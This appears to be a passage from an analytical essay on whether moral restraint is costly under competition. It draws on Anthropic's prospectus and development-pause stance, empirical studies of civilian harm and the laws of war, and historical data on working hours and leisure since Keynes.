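Anthropic has not taken the same line on how fast it develops AI. Its leaders have called for the industry to slow down, but thezvi reads its share prospectus as saying that the company will not do so alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, and it wants any further restraint to apply across the industry. Its business plan relies on AI systems that help to build their successors, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a related warning that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures. Because investors do not like to read about sacrifices, the prospectus may understate what the company would give up.

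The growth gap may explain why a company would keep a ban on certain military uses but make a pause in development conditional. The ban removes some sales, while a pause puts growth at risk. If revenue growing at 45 per cent a quarter stood still for three months, the company would be left with 69 per cent of the revenue it would otherwise have had, compared with about 92 per cent after the supposed $3 billion loss. If it then grew as fast as its rivals, it would fall no further behind. But if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a developer that falls behind also grows more slowly afterwards, and the loss keeps growing. A complete halt in revenue growth is an extreme case, because a company that stops training new models can go on selling the old ones.

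A limit that depends on what rivals do accomplishes little unless someone can bind them too. When sanctions are below the threshold, firms that restrain themselves lose ground to competitors, however sincere they are, so even a firm that wants the limit has a reason to ask the state to impose it on everyone.

The limits that Anthropic keeps on its own depend on who controls it. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, and it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that is supposed to protect that purpose. According to thezvi, however, the founders will run the company through a special class of share for as long as enough of them stay, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust. This arrangement protects the company's limits from an outside buyer but not from the founders, who could have accepted the department's terms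 in February and had billions of dollars to gain by doing so.

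## War records: what restraint under the laws of armed conflict costs

A company that turns down a contract loses income but can usually carry on as a smaller business, while an army that refuses to shell a village may lose soldiers, ground or the whole war. No court reliably punishes an enemy who breaks the rules while the fighting lasts, and a country under attack cannot choose a more honest opponent. If moral constraints are a large and continuing disadvantage anywhere, they should be in war.

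The main rules are in treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their 1977 protocols. Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may aim only at combatants and military targets, not civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, they may attack a military target knowing that nearby civilians will probably die, unless those deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. They may not kill enemies who surrender, and they must give prisoners food, shelter and medical care.

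Distinction and the ban on killing prisoners are side constraints. Proportionality works more like a constraint with a finite weight, because it allows more harm to civilians as the target becomes more valuable. An army can therefore kill many civilians without breaking the law. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War* cites the political scientist Alexander Downes's estimate that 43 to 54 million noncombatants died as a result of war in the twentieth century, but this estimate does not separate lawful from unlawful deaths.

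### Whether treaties restrain armies

The political scientist James Morrow argues that the laws of war work largely through reciprocity. Treaties tell each side what conduct to expect from the other, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of his work in New Rambler Review. Morrow (2014) argues in *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* that if one side's self-control fails, the threat that the other will respond in kind enforces the bargain.

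Morrow's statistics partly support this. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) found that democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified. In *Order within anarchy*, he adds that compliance depends on how much scope individuals have to break a rule. Only a high command can order a poison gas attack, so the victims know whom to hold responsible. But any soldier can shoot a prisoner, and the other side may not know whether he was following orders.

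In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Valentino, Huth and Croco analysed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than countries that had not. This was also true of democracies and of wars in which both sides had signed.

The two results are compatible if reciprocity protects some people better than others. Both armies usually hold prisoners, so either can retaliate against those it holds. Retaliating against enemy civilians requires the means to reach them, and a losing country often lacks bombers or has lost control of the border. Civilians themselves can rarely punish the army that harms them.

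Ratification may also be a poor measure of commitment. States may sign the treaties they already intend to obey, in which case Morrow's democracies would have complied without ratifying. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* avoided this problem with a survey experiment and found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. But survey respondents do not face the risk of losing a war, so their answers may not predict what states do in one.

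An army that obeys the laws of war only while its enemy does is keeping a bargain, much as Gauthier's constrained maximiser would. The legal texts do not make humane treatment conditional on the enemy's conduct. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that humanitarian practice nevertheless depends on reciprocity in a broader sense, which includes the hope that the enemy, or the world, will see a lawful army as deserving the same treatment.

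### When states start to attack civilians

Downes (2006) gives two reasons why states target civilians in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*. Some are desperate to win a long war of attrition and to save their own soldiers' lives, and others want to annex land and see the people living on it as a threat. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes finds that democracies have been especially likely to target civilians in desperate circumstances. He argues that in the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq, democracies could defeat a much weaker opponent quickly without intentionally targeting civilians. Their restraint in those wars is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if restraint meant a longer war or more deaths among their own soldiers.

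This pattern makes it hard to tell from the record of victories and defeats whether attacking civilians helps states win. Suppose states attack civilians only when they are losing, that doing so raises their chance of victory from 20 to 30 per cent, and that all other states win 60 per cent of the time. States that attacked civilians would then win half as often as the rest, even though the attacks helped them. Wars of conquest could make such attacks look more effective than they are, because a state strong enough to annex its neighbour would probably have won without them.

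Cochran and Downes's *It's a Crime, but Is It a Blunder?* (2010), a study of wars from 1816 to 2003, separates two kinds of attack. Coercive attacks are meant to persuade the enemy's government to surrender, while eliminationist attacks remove a population from the territory. In the best-known case against coercive attacks, *Bombing to Win* (1996), Robert Pape argued that killing an enemy's civilians stiffens resistance, and that bombing extracts concessions when it defeats the enemy's military plans. His argument does not apply to eliminationist attacks, because a state that expels a population can get the land without persuading anyone.

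### Shelling in Chechnya

Civil wars allow closer comparisons, because one side may bomb one village and spare another like it. The usual argument for restraint in such wars concerns incentives. If soldiers punish only villagers who help the rebels, a villager can stay safe by not helping. But if artillery kills one villager in twenty regardless of what they do, staying neutral brings no safety, and joining the rebels may bring some.

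Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, tested this argument in Chechnya, where Russia was fighting separatist and Islamist rebels. He studied 159 artillery strikes on or near villages and towns between 2000 and 2005. Most came from a base that followed a Russian doctrine of firing at random intervals to keep rebels from moving. At the other base, the main causes were drunk soldiers and accidents. Lyall matched each shelled village with a similar one not shelled at that time, and counted rebel attacks in both for 90 days before and after the strike.

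Average attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages, but only from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Lyall attributes the difference, a 24 per cent reduction, to the shelling. Rebels did not seem to have moved their attacks elsewhere, since neighbouring villages showed no significant difference. Lyall suggests that villagers may have blamed the rebels for drawing fire and pressed them to stop.

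Lyall estimates that the strikes prevented about 81 attacks, which would have killed 71 soldiers on the Russian side. The strikes killed at least 265 people, nearly four for each soldier saved. Lyall says such strikes are war crimes and morally abhorrent.

The figures can also be read as an estimate of the continuing losses from restraint. If the Russians had not fired these shells, they would have lost about 71 more soldiers. At least 5,000 Russian soldiers had died in the war since 1999, so restraint would have raised their losses by less than 2 per cent. This estimate leaves out unrecorded strikes and any effect after 90 days, which could raise or lower the total. Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about the outcome of the war. He also could not compare shelling with an attempt to win the villagers over, because the Russians did not make one.

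The estimate also depends on how random the strikes were. A writer on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, doubted that they were truly random. If the gunners chose villages where they expected trouble to fade, a decline that would have happened anyway would look like an effect of the shelling. Lyall's matching reduces this risk, since the paired villages had similar numbers of attacks and Russian raids beforehand, but it cannot remove differences that only the gunners knew about.

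### Bombing in Vietnam

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, found the opposite effect. They used American records from the second half of 1969 that rated more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets on a scale from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. They checked whether American planes had bombed within two kilometres of each hamlet.

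Among hamlets that the insurgents fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still fully under their control in December, compared with 51 per cent of the others. This comparison could mislead, since the Americans bombed insurgent strongholds about ten times as often as government ones. Kocher and colleagues therefore matched bombed hamlets with similar ones that were not bombed. Among hamlets contested in July, those that were bombed were about ten percentage points less likely to be under government control in December.

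They also used a second method, which is less believable than the matched comparison. They predicted which hamlets the Americans would bomb in September from insurgent control in July and August, then related the predicted bombing to control in December. This works only if, after accounting for control in September, control in July and August affected control in December solely through the bombing. Dell and Querubin (2017) think that is unlikely. One version of the estimate also implies that bombing moved a hamlet nine points towards the insurgents, on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5.

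Dell and Querubin, in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found a better source of chance variation. The American military computed a security score for each hamlet from 169 questions and rounded it to a whole number before printing it. Hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were almost equally secure, but the printout showed a 2 for the first and a 3 for the second. The air force used the printed scores in planning its strikes and was significantly more likely to bomb hamlets just below a cut-off than those just above it. In a 1969 pilot, the military computed the scores but did not distribute them, and falling below a cut-off made no difference.

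The table shows their estimates of what happened when bombing rose from none to the average level in their sample.

| Outcome | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| **Village has a local Viet Cong guerrilla squad** | +27 points |
| **Viet Cong's political branch is active** | +25 points |
| **Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians** | +9 points |
| **Local government collects taxes** | −25 points |
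| **People have access to primary school** | −16 points |
| **People take part in noncommunist civic groups** | −13 points |

The first figure is large, given that only 38 per cent of villages in the sample had such a squad. Dell and Querubin found little evidence that bombing one village changed security in those nearby. Their method measures the effect only on hamlets near the cut-offs, where the score could change the decision, but these are the hamlets that matter to a commander considering slightly more or less restraint.

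They also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. On one side, the US Marines lived among villagers and ran development projects, while on the other, the Army relied on overwhelming firepower. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there had a better opinion of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. Restraint may explain only part of the difference, because the Marines also provided protection and aid and differed from the Army in other ways.

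### Why the results differ

Kocher and colleagues offer two explanations for their disagreement with Lyall. Lyall counted rebel attacks, whereas they measured who controlled each hamlet, and a village under complete rebel control may see few attacks because nobody is left to fight. The rebel organisations also differed. Chechen rebels were mostly local men whose neighbours could put pressure on them, while the Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from outside the village.

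The amount of violence may matter as well. Zhukov (2023) argues that repression provokes more resistance up to a threshold, beyond which the opposition can no longer replace its losses and civilians conclude that supporting it is the more dangerous choice. He reports evidence for this threshold in Chechnya and across countries.

Suppose a government has a 50 per cent chance of defeating a rebellion if it spares civilians, 35 per cent if it kills some of them, and 65 per cent if it kills on a scale beyond the threshold. A government that would never kill on that scale does best to spare civilians as far as it can, because moderate brutality would lower its chance of winning. But its chance is still 15 points lower than that of a government willing to do anything. The Vietnam studies do not settle how realistic this example is. Dell and Querubin note that the Americans dropped about 500 pounds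 of explosives for each resident of South Vietnam without suppressing the insurgency.

### What civilians do in return

Studies of Iraq help explain how sparing civilians can help an army. Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro compared killings of civilians by each side with the violence over the next few weeks. In Shapiro's (2014) summary, *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, insurgent attacks rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. But attacks did not fall after insurgents killed civilians in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, or rise after Coalition forces killed civilians in ethnically mixed areas.

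Information from civilians is probably one reason. Shaver and Shapiro, in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, used declassified records of tips to Coalition forces in Iraq and found that Iraqis gave fewer tips after Coalition forces accidentally killed civilians and more after insurgents killed them. Wright, Condra and colleagues, in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, found that Afghans also gave security forces intelligence after insurgents had harmed civilians.

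Civilians who can inform on either side can reward restraint with information, as customers reward honesty in the commitment models. The inhabitants of an enemy city cannot offer attacking pilots anything comparable, so an air force is less likely to gain as much as it loses by showing them restraint.

An enemy may also exploit the constraint. Hathaway (2024) reports in *War Unbound* that Israel maintains Hamas operates in civilian buildings in Gaza and in tunnels beneath them, perhaps because the law puts such buildings off limits. An army that will not attack near civilians invites its enemy to move there, which puts the army at a greater disadvantage than if the enemy stayed put. Proportionality limits this advantage for the enemy, since a building that fighters use can become a lawful target, but it also requires the attacker to keep taking the civilians inside into account. Hathaway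 reports more than 30,000 deaths in Gaza by March 2024.

### One firefight and the whole war

In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who had just taken command of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, told his officers to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Many soldiers complained that this left them exposed. Coalition deaths rose in 2009 and again in 2010, but the United States was also sending tens of thousands more troops and attacking Taliban strongholds, so those totals do not isolate the directive's effect on coalition deaths.

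A better estimate of what the directive might have saved comes from a study of 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes in Afghanistan. The American broadcaster PRI (2013) reported its finding that each incident that harmed civilians led on average to six more clashes with insurgents. At that rate, 1,000 such incidents would account for nearly a quarter of all the clashes. Dell and Querubin describe the same research as finding an association over six weeks to six months in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. An association could also arise if soldiers kill more civilians in places where fighting is already increasing.

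The importance of this number becomes clear when the danger to soldiers in one firefight is set against the danger later. Let r be the expected number of extra soldiers' deaths if a patrol does not call in an air strike, q the chance that the strike would harm civilians, n the number of extra clashes that would follow, and d the average number of soldiers who die in a clash. Restraint saves soldiers' lives overall if

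r < q × n × d

Suppose that r is 0.02, q is 0.2 and d is 0.03. Restraint then saves soldiers' lives overall if n, the number of extra clashes, is above 3.3. Sparing the house leads to 0.02 expected deaths. It prevents 0.036 if n is six, but only 0.006 if n is one. Restraint can therefore raise an army's losses in nearly every firefight and still lower them over a year, but this depends on n, which researchers have not established.

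Even when restraint is better on balance, the soldiers who take the risk may not be the ones who benefit. A platoon may lose a man by holding its fire today, while a tip from an Afghan farmer next month saves someone in another unit. Soldiers on a short tour also have less reason to protect local goodwill than the troops who replace them. Commanders therefore have to impose restraint, as McChrystal did, rather than rely on each patrol to choose it.

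Losses in single firefights can also affect the war through politics at home. *Losing on the Home Front?* used surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in Afghanistan, comparing answers given before and after soldiers died. Deaths increased news coverage of the war and public demand for withdrawal. A rule that leads to a few more soldiers' deaths now but fewer insurgents later may fail because voters end the war before the benefit arrives. By the same reasoning, insurgents can succeed without winning any battles if they keep killing soldiers for long enough.

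### Prisoners and surrender

Sparing prisoners can help an army by giving enemy soldiers a reason to stop fighting. If the men in a surrounded unit think they have a 60 per cent chance of surviving by fighting on, they will surrender if they believe prisoners have a better chance than that, and otherwise fight. If the final assault would kill 20 of the attackers, an army known for killing prisoners would lose those 20 soldiers, while one known for sparing them would only have to feed and guard its captives.

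The end of the Second World War in Europe fits this reasoning. Many German units fled west in 1945 to surrender to the Americans and British instead of the Soviet army. Roughly a third of German prisoners died in Soviet captivity, compared with well under 1 per cent in American and British hands. But German soldiers also preferred the Western armies because they feared revenge for what Germany had done in the Soviet Union, a fear which years of Nazi propaganda had increased. The example supports the idea that soldiers consider how their captors will treat them, but it doesn't show how many lives the Western armies saved by treating prisoners better.

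Cruelty to prisoners can also be a deliberate strategy. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) describes Japan's Enemy Airmen Act of 1942, which classified air raids on Japan as violations of international law and punished captured airmen with death or at least ten years in prison. A Japanese colonel who took part in killing prisoners later testified that the act was meant to prevent further raids and would start an anti-war movement by frightening American mothers. The raids instead became far heavier, and in 1948 a military commission convicted the colonel and 24 other officers. One failure does not prove that such threats never work, but they give the enemy no reason to stop if it expects to win soon and can then put the killers on trial.

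### Countries that left the treaties

In 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided that obeying the 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines had become too dangerous. The convention bans the weapon completely, even if an enemy uses it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. In March 2025 Lithuania had already left the convention against cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives. Russia never joined either convention.

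In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in choosing weapons. They added that they would still observe humanitarian law, including the protection of civilians. In their view, they were giving up the ban on anti-personnel mines while keeping the rule of distinction between soldiers and civilians. Opponents reply that the ban is hard to separate from that rule, because a mine explodes whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it, and may still do so decades after the war.

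The ministers had a reasonable military argument. Mines slow an invader down, and a small country needs time for its allies to arrive. If a few days' delay decides whether the capital falls, goodwill gained later cannot make up for the lack of mines, as it might in a long war against insurgents. However, none of these countries had yet faced an invasion without mines, so the ministers were relying on a prediction. Finland and Poland had joined the convention only in 2012, when war with Russia seemed much less likely, and they left once the ban seemed likely to weaken their defences. Downes found that democracies tend to abandon restraint towards civilians for a similar reason.

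A country can withdraw from the landmine convention with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. The Baltic states, Finland and Poland could leave because they were at peace. Ukraine was at war and could not leave this way. In the summer of 2025 its government, which accused Russia of using mines on a huge scale, announced that it was suspending the convention, a step the text does not provide for.

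## Working-time records: why productivity growth did not bring Keynes's leisure

Nearly everyone has to decide how much to work. Leisure is an obvious example of a value that competition can erode, because people who work while others rest can get ahead. It is also better documented than honesty or restraint in war, because employers and governments have recorded working hours since the nineteenth century. Workers have become many times more productive since then, so they could have taken far more leisure without becoming poorer.

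### Keynes's forecast

The economist John Maynard Keynes expected productivity growth to bring more leisure. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He expected that humanity would then have solved the problem of subsistence, or be close to solving it, as long as there were no important wars and no important increase in population.

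Keynes was less definite about hours. He thought people would still need some work to be content, and suggested that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would be enough for most. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He admitted that relative needs might be insatiable, but expected people to satisfy the absolute ones and then turn to other things.

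Keynes's essay also proposes deferring a value. He wrote that avarice and usury must remain our gods for at least another hundred years, because only they could lead people out of economic necessity. After that, people could again regard the love of money as detestable. The hospital builder plans the same kind of deferral within a single career.

Keynes saw how such a plan could fail. He mocked the man who loves his cat's kittens rather than his cat, and in truth only the kittens' kittens. He also quoted a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a tailor comes to collect a debt. The Professor offers to double it if the tailor will wait another year. The tailor agrees every time, so he never gets his money.

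Keynes was right about income growth. A commentator for ArtsJournal (2023) put American income per head in 2022 at about six times its 1922 level, after inflation. Ramey and Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, found that American output per hour in 2005 was already 5.6 times its 1930 level. But they estimated that leisure per person rose by only 3 per cent over the same period.

### What the records count

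A fifteen-hour week is 780 hours a year. *The times they are not changin’* (Huberman and Minns, 2007) collects records of annual hours per worker for 14 countries, including these five.

| Country | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| **Britain** | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| **Germany** | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
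| **France** | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| **Netherlands** | 3,274 | 2,942 | 2,156 | 1,709 | 1,352 |

The figures for 1870 and 1913 cover only full-time production workers, while the later ones include part-timers, which makes the long-run fall look larger. Even so, the Dutch, who had the shortest working year in the sample in 2000, averaged 26 hours a week over the whole year. British workers' hours would have had to fall by about 1.1 per cent a year from 1929 to reach Keynes's fifteen hours in a century.

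Other measures of working time give different results for the same country. Ramey and Francis tracked how Americans used their time from 1900 to 2005, although they warn that some of the early estimates are very uncertain.

| Measure | Change in hours per week, 1900–2005 |
|---|---|
| **Paid work per employed person** | down almost 16 |
| **Paid work per person of working age** | down 5 to 6 |
| **Paid work per person aged 25 to 54** | no change |
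| **Leisure per person aged 14 and over** | up 4 |
| **Leisure per person aged 65 and over** | up 14 |

The average worker now works much less, but more women have paid jobs, and among people aged 25 to 54 their extra hours made up for the decline in men's hours. Young people work less because they spend more time at school, which Ramey and Francis do not count as leisure. Older people gained the most leisure because fewer of them have jobs.

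The result also depends on what counts as leisure. Ramey and Francis classified activities partly using a 1985 survey in which people rated how much they enjoyed each one. Paid work scored 7 out of 10, housework 5.8 and laundry 4.8, so Ramey and Francis counted housework and laundry as work. They counted playing with children, which scored 8.8, as leisure, but not most other child care.

Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, found a much larger increase. In their working paper, leisure rose between 1965 and 2003 by 7.9 hours a week for men, mainly because they did less paid work, and by 6 hours for women, who did 5 more hours of paid work but about 11 fewer hours of housework and other unpaid work at home. Aguiar and Hurst adjusted for changes in the make-up of the population and counted only adults. They point out that an early version of Ramey and Francis's figures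 included children, who have more free time than adults. Because children's share of the population fell, an average that includes them understates the growth in adults' leisure.

### Why a richer worker may not work less

Suppose a worker's pay doubles from 20 to 40 an hour. An hour off now costs her 40 in lost earnings instead of 20, which gives her a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But she can also afford more of everything she likes, including time off, which gives her a reason to work less. This is the income effect.

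A fixed tax of 800 a week would separate the two effects. If she still worked 40 hours, she would have 800 to spend, as before, but each extra hour would now earn her 40. Assume that she always spends 60 per cent of her potential income on leisure, where potential income is what she could spend if she worked all 100 hours. She would then work 52 hours. If the government abolished the tax, she would take 12 more hours of leisure and return to a 40-hour week. The two effects cancel out, so she would work 40 hours however much her pay rose.

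Many economists' models assume that hours stay constant as productivity grows, because American hours per person were roughly constant after the Second World War. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that postwar America was an exception. Across countries and over more than a century, hours have fallen by a little less than 0.5 per cent a year. In their working paper, they note that hours per worker kept falling in America too, and they attribute the stable hours per person to a rise in the share of people with jobs. They conclude that Keynes was wildly wrong about the size of the change but right about its direction.

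In their model, the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect. When output per hour grows by a factor G, hours change by a factor of

G to the power −ν

If output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year and hours fall by 0.4 per cent, ν is about 0.2. An eightfold rise in productivity then cuts a 40-hour week to about 26 hours. Cutting it to 15 hours would require a ν of about 0.47. Roughly speaking, Keynes expected people to take nearly half of their productivity growth as free time, and they have taken about a fifth.

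The formula describes what people chose but doesn't explain why. If the worker in the example simply likes goods, she has lost nothing to competition. But she might have wanted a 30-hour week and been unable to find a job that offered it.

Aguiar and Hurst found that more and less educated Americans had about the same amount of leisure in 1965, but that the less educated gained the most leisure over the next four decades, although educated people's pay rose faster. Income and substitution effects alone do not easily explain this pattern. Leisure has risen with incomes over time, but at any one time people with higher incomes tend to have less of it. People who take more time off have therefore also come to have a smaller share of income.

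### New goods, rank and unequal pay

One explanation is that people kept finding new things to buy. Huberman and Minns report that American unions stopped pressing for shorter hours after the war as workers rushed to buy consumer goods, while European unions pushed their governments for shorter days. On this account, workers chose goods over leisure, and a worker who wanted more free time could have had it by doing without a second car.

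Keynes's relative needs provide another explanation. Bowles and Park, as described by Huberman and Minns, argue that people work longer to keep up with the spending of the rich, so hours rise with inequality. Suppose two families both want the only house near a good school. If each works ten extra hours a week to bid more, the price rises and the same family gets the house as before. But a family that refused the extra hours would lose the house. Taking more leisure therefore puts a family at a disadvantage, although both would gain from a rule that limited their hours.

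Unequal pay can also lengthen hours without envy. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman argue that people who work longer move up the pay scale, so extra hours bring a larger reward when pay is more unequal. Huberman and Minns think this account best fits salaried staff in large modern firms. They found that larger pay differences within occupations also went with longer hours before 1900, but either explanation fits this pattern.

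*Labor's Paradise Lost*, an article in Project Syndicate, reports that well-off people took most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. If so, many workers never got the pay rise that Keynes expected them to exchange for leisure.

### Why Europeans work less than Americans

In 2000, Americans worked 415 hours a year more than Germans. Edward Prescott attributed the difference between American and European hours to taxes. The worker from the earlier example shows how this might work. If she earns 20 an hour and pays 40 per cent tax, she keeps 12 from each extra hour. If the state returns the revenue to her in services of equal value, which she receives however little she works, she will work about 29 hours a week. With a tax of 20 per cent, she will work about 35. If the state wasted the money, she would work 40 hours at either rate, because the tax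 would also make her poorer, which would offset her weaker incentive to work. Prescott's explanation therefore depends on how governments use the revenue as well as on the tax rate.

Alberto Alesina and colleagues attributed most of the gap in annual hours to labour regulations and unions. They also suggested that families and neighbours prefer to take time off together. A worker who bargains alone for a free week in August may find that her friends are at work, while a law can give everyone the same week. In 2000, German workers had 42.5 days of holiday a year and Americans had 20. This difference accounts for almost half of the gap in annual hours between them.

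Huberman and Minns object that the gap is much older than these explanations suggest. In 1870, Germans had 13 days off and Americans had 4. Weekly hours also fell faster in Europe than in North America and Australia between 1870 and 1913. They link this partly to rising wages and partly to the spread of the vote. In Belgium, for example, a series of laws shortened the working week after all men gained the vote in 1893. But these factors do not fully explain why workers in the newer countries already worked such long hours for their level of income in 1870. In *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, Henning (2019) uses New Zealand's history to challenge their method and conclusions.

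Under the tax explanation, people work shorter hours because taxes reduce what they earn from extra work, and they need not be especially attached to leisure. If laws and unions explain the short hours, the case is closer to that of the fishers of Alanya, who agreed on limits so that nobody had to fish harder just because everyone else did.

### The rat race in law firms

Large law firms are the clearest case of leisure being a competitive disadvantage. Partners share the firm's income, so if 50 partners split it equally and one turns down an hour's work worth 400, she loses only 8. The partners therefore want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who will work hard without much financial incentive.

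Law firm partners cannot directly see how willing an associate is to work hard, but they can see how many hours the associate bills to clients. Using data from two large firms, Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) argue in *Rat Race Redux* that relying on billed hours in promotion decisions causes associates to work inefficiently long hours.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the firm earns 1 from each hour an associate works and pays it all to her. The tiredness and lost free time from working h hours a week are as bad for a keen associate as losing h² ÷ 120 in pay, and for an ordinary one as losing h² ÷ 80. The table shows each associate's pay minus this loss.

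| Hours per week | Ordinary associate | Keen associate |
|---|---|---|
| **40** | 20 | 26.7 |
| **60** | 15 | 30 |
| **80** | 0 | 26.7 |

Without promotions, ordinary associates would work 40 hours a week and keen ones 60. Suppose that a partnership is worth an extra 20 a week and the firm wants to give it only to keen associates. If it promotes everyone who works 60 hours, an ordinary associate nets 35 by working 60, compared with 20 by working 40. The firm has to raise the standard to 80 hours before she no longer gains by passing as keen. Keen associates will meet this standard because they net 46.7 with a partnership and 30 without one. But the burden of their last 20 hours is 23.3, and those hours bring in only 20.

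A single firm cannot easily go back to 60 hours, because it would attract ordinary associates from other firms and fill its partnership with people who want to work 40. A rule that limited every firm to 60 hours would remove the waste, but firms would then need another way to tell the two types apart. An associate who would be an excellent partner but wants to spend her evenings with her children looks the same as an ordinary one. She loses the partnership as well as the pay for the hours she doesn't work.

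Surveys of young lawyers fit this account. In Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007), most respondents were willing to take a proportional pay cut for shorter hours, but most partners and consultants rejected the idea. A former chairman of one large firm doubted that it could work at a firm that wanted to be very successful. WorkLife (2024) reported a later survey of more than 500 young associates, in which over half said they would accept lower pay for fewer billable hours.

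The survey answers are weak evidence, because people often say they would pay for things, such as Fair Trade coffee, and then do not. WorkLife also quotes recruiters who think young workers mainly want better mental health support and a more supportive culture.

Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reports that billing more hours alone was not associated with significantly higher pay among partners, who have already won the promotion. Higher pay was associated mainly with bringing in clients and charging higher rates. This would fit the idea that long hours serve partly to identify future partners, but clients may simply be worth more to a firm than hours.

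### What a four-day week can test

Some employers have tried a four-day week on full pay. If hours fall from 40 to 32, output per hour must rise by 25 per cent to keep total output the same. A small shortfall can be serious. A firm with sales of 100, wages of 70 and other costs of 20 makes a profit of 10, which a 10 per cent fall in sales would wipe out.

Such a shortfall is hard to detect in an office where output can't be counted. Revenue over six months depends on many things besides hours, and staff who want to keep their free Fridays have a reason to report that all is well and to work unusually hard during the trial. Firms that volunteer probably also expect to succeed. A fair test would be to shorten hours at a random selection of willing firms, then compare their output with that of the others for several years.

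A successful trial of a four-day week would show that a group can shorten its hours together, but not that one person can do so alone. When everyone stops work on Thursday, nobody falls behind by taking Friday off. In a law firm, this would end the contest between associates for as long as they kept to the rule, but the firm would still have to compete with firms that work five days.

### Whether countries with shorter hours fall behind

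Closer trade has not pushed all countries towards long working hours, as it should have if competition penalised short ones. Huberman (2004) found in *Working Hours of the World Unite* that globalisation between 1870 and 1913 did not cause a race to the bottom in working time. Huberman and Minns found that countries' hours also diverged after 1970, when trade was again expanding.

One reason is that workers can pay for their own leisure. If a German works 20 per cent fewer hours than an American, earns 20 per cent less over the year and produces as much per hour, her employer's labour cost per car is the same. The employer falls behind only if hourly pay rises to offset the lost hours, or if expensive machines stand idle while she is on holiday.

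A country with short hours can look fully competitive when measured by output per hour. Across 21 countries between 1955 and 2010, Boppart and Krusell found that faster growth in output per hour went with larger falls in working hours, except in South Korea. They interpret this as richer people choosing more leisure, so it is not evidence that leisure makes people more productive. Shorter hours can also raise output per hour by removing the least productive work. Suppose someone produces 30 units an hour for 35 hours, then tires and produces 10 an hour for another 5. If she stops at 35 hours, her output per hour rises from 27.5 to 30, but her total output falls from 1,100 to 1,050.

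Countries with short hours lose ground in total output. In 1973, workers in Huberman and Minns's European countries worked 97 per cent as many hours as those in the United States, Canada and Australia, but by 2000 they worked only 84 per cent as many. If output per hour had grown equally fast in both groups, European output per worker would have fallen by about 13.5 per cent relative to the others, or about 0.5 per cent a year. A growth gap of that size would matter a great deal if it lasted for centuries.

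But the gap in growth lasts only while hours are falling faster in one place than in the other. Once European hours settle at a lower level, output can grow as fast as elsewhere, provided that Europeans invest the same share of it and adopt new technology as quickly. If hours keep falling everywhere, the gap depends only on the difference in speed. If they fall by 0.5 per cent a year in one country and 0.3 per cent in another, the first country's output falls by 0.2 per cent a year relative to the second's, and takes almost 350 years to halve.

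A smaller total output matters most when countries compete for power. A country that produces 13.5 per cent less than an otherwise equal rival has to spend 2.3 per cent of its income to buy the army its rival gets for 2 per cent. But its people have spare hours they could work in an emergency, and American hours rose far above their usual trend during the Second World War. A country that values leisure can give some of it up while the danger lasts, but one that refuses on principle to use landmines cannot use them, even temporarily, without breaking its rule.

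## Population records: religious communities with costly practices

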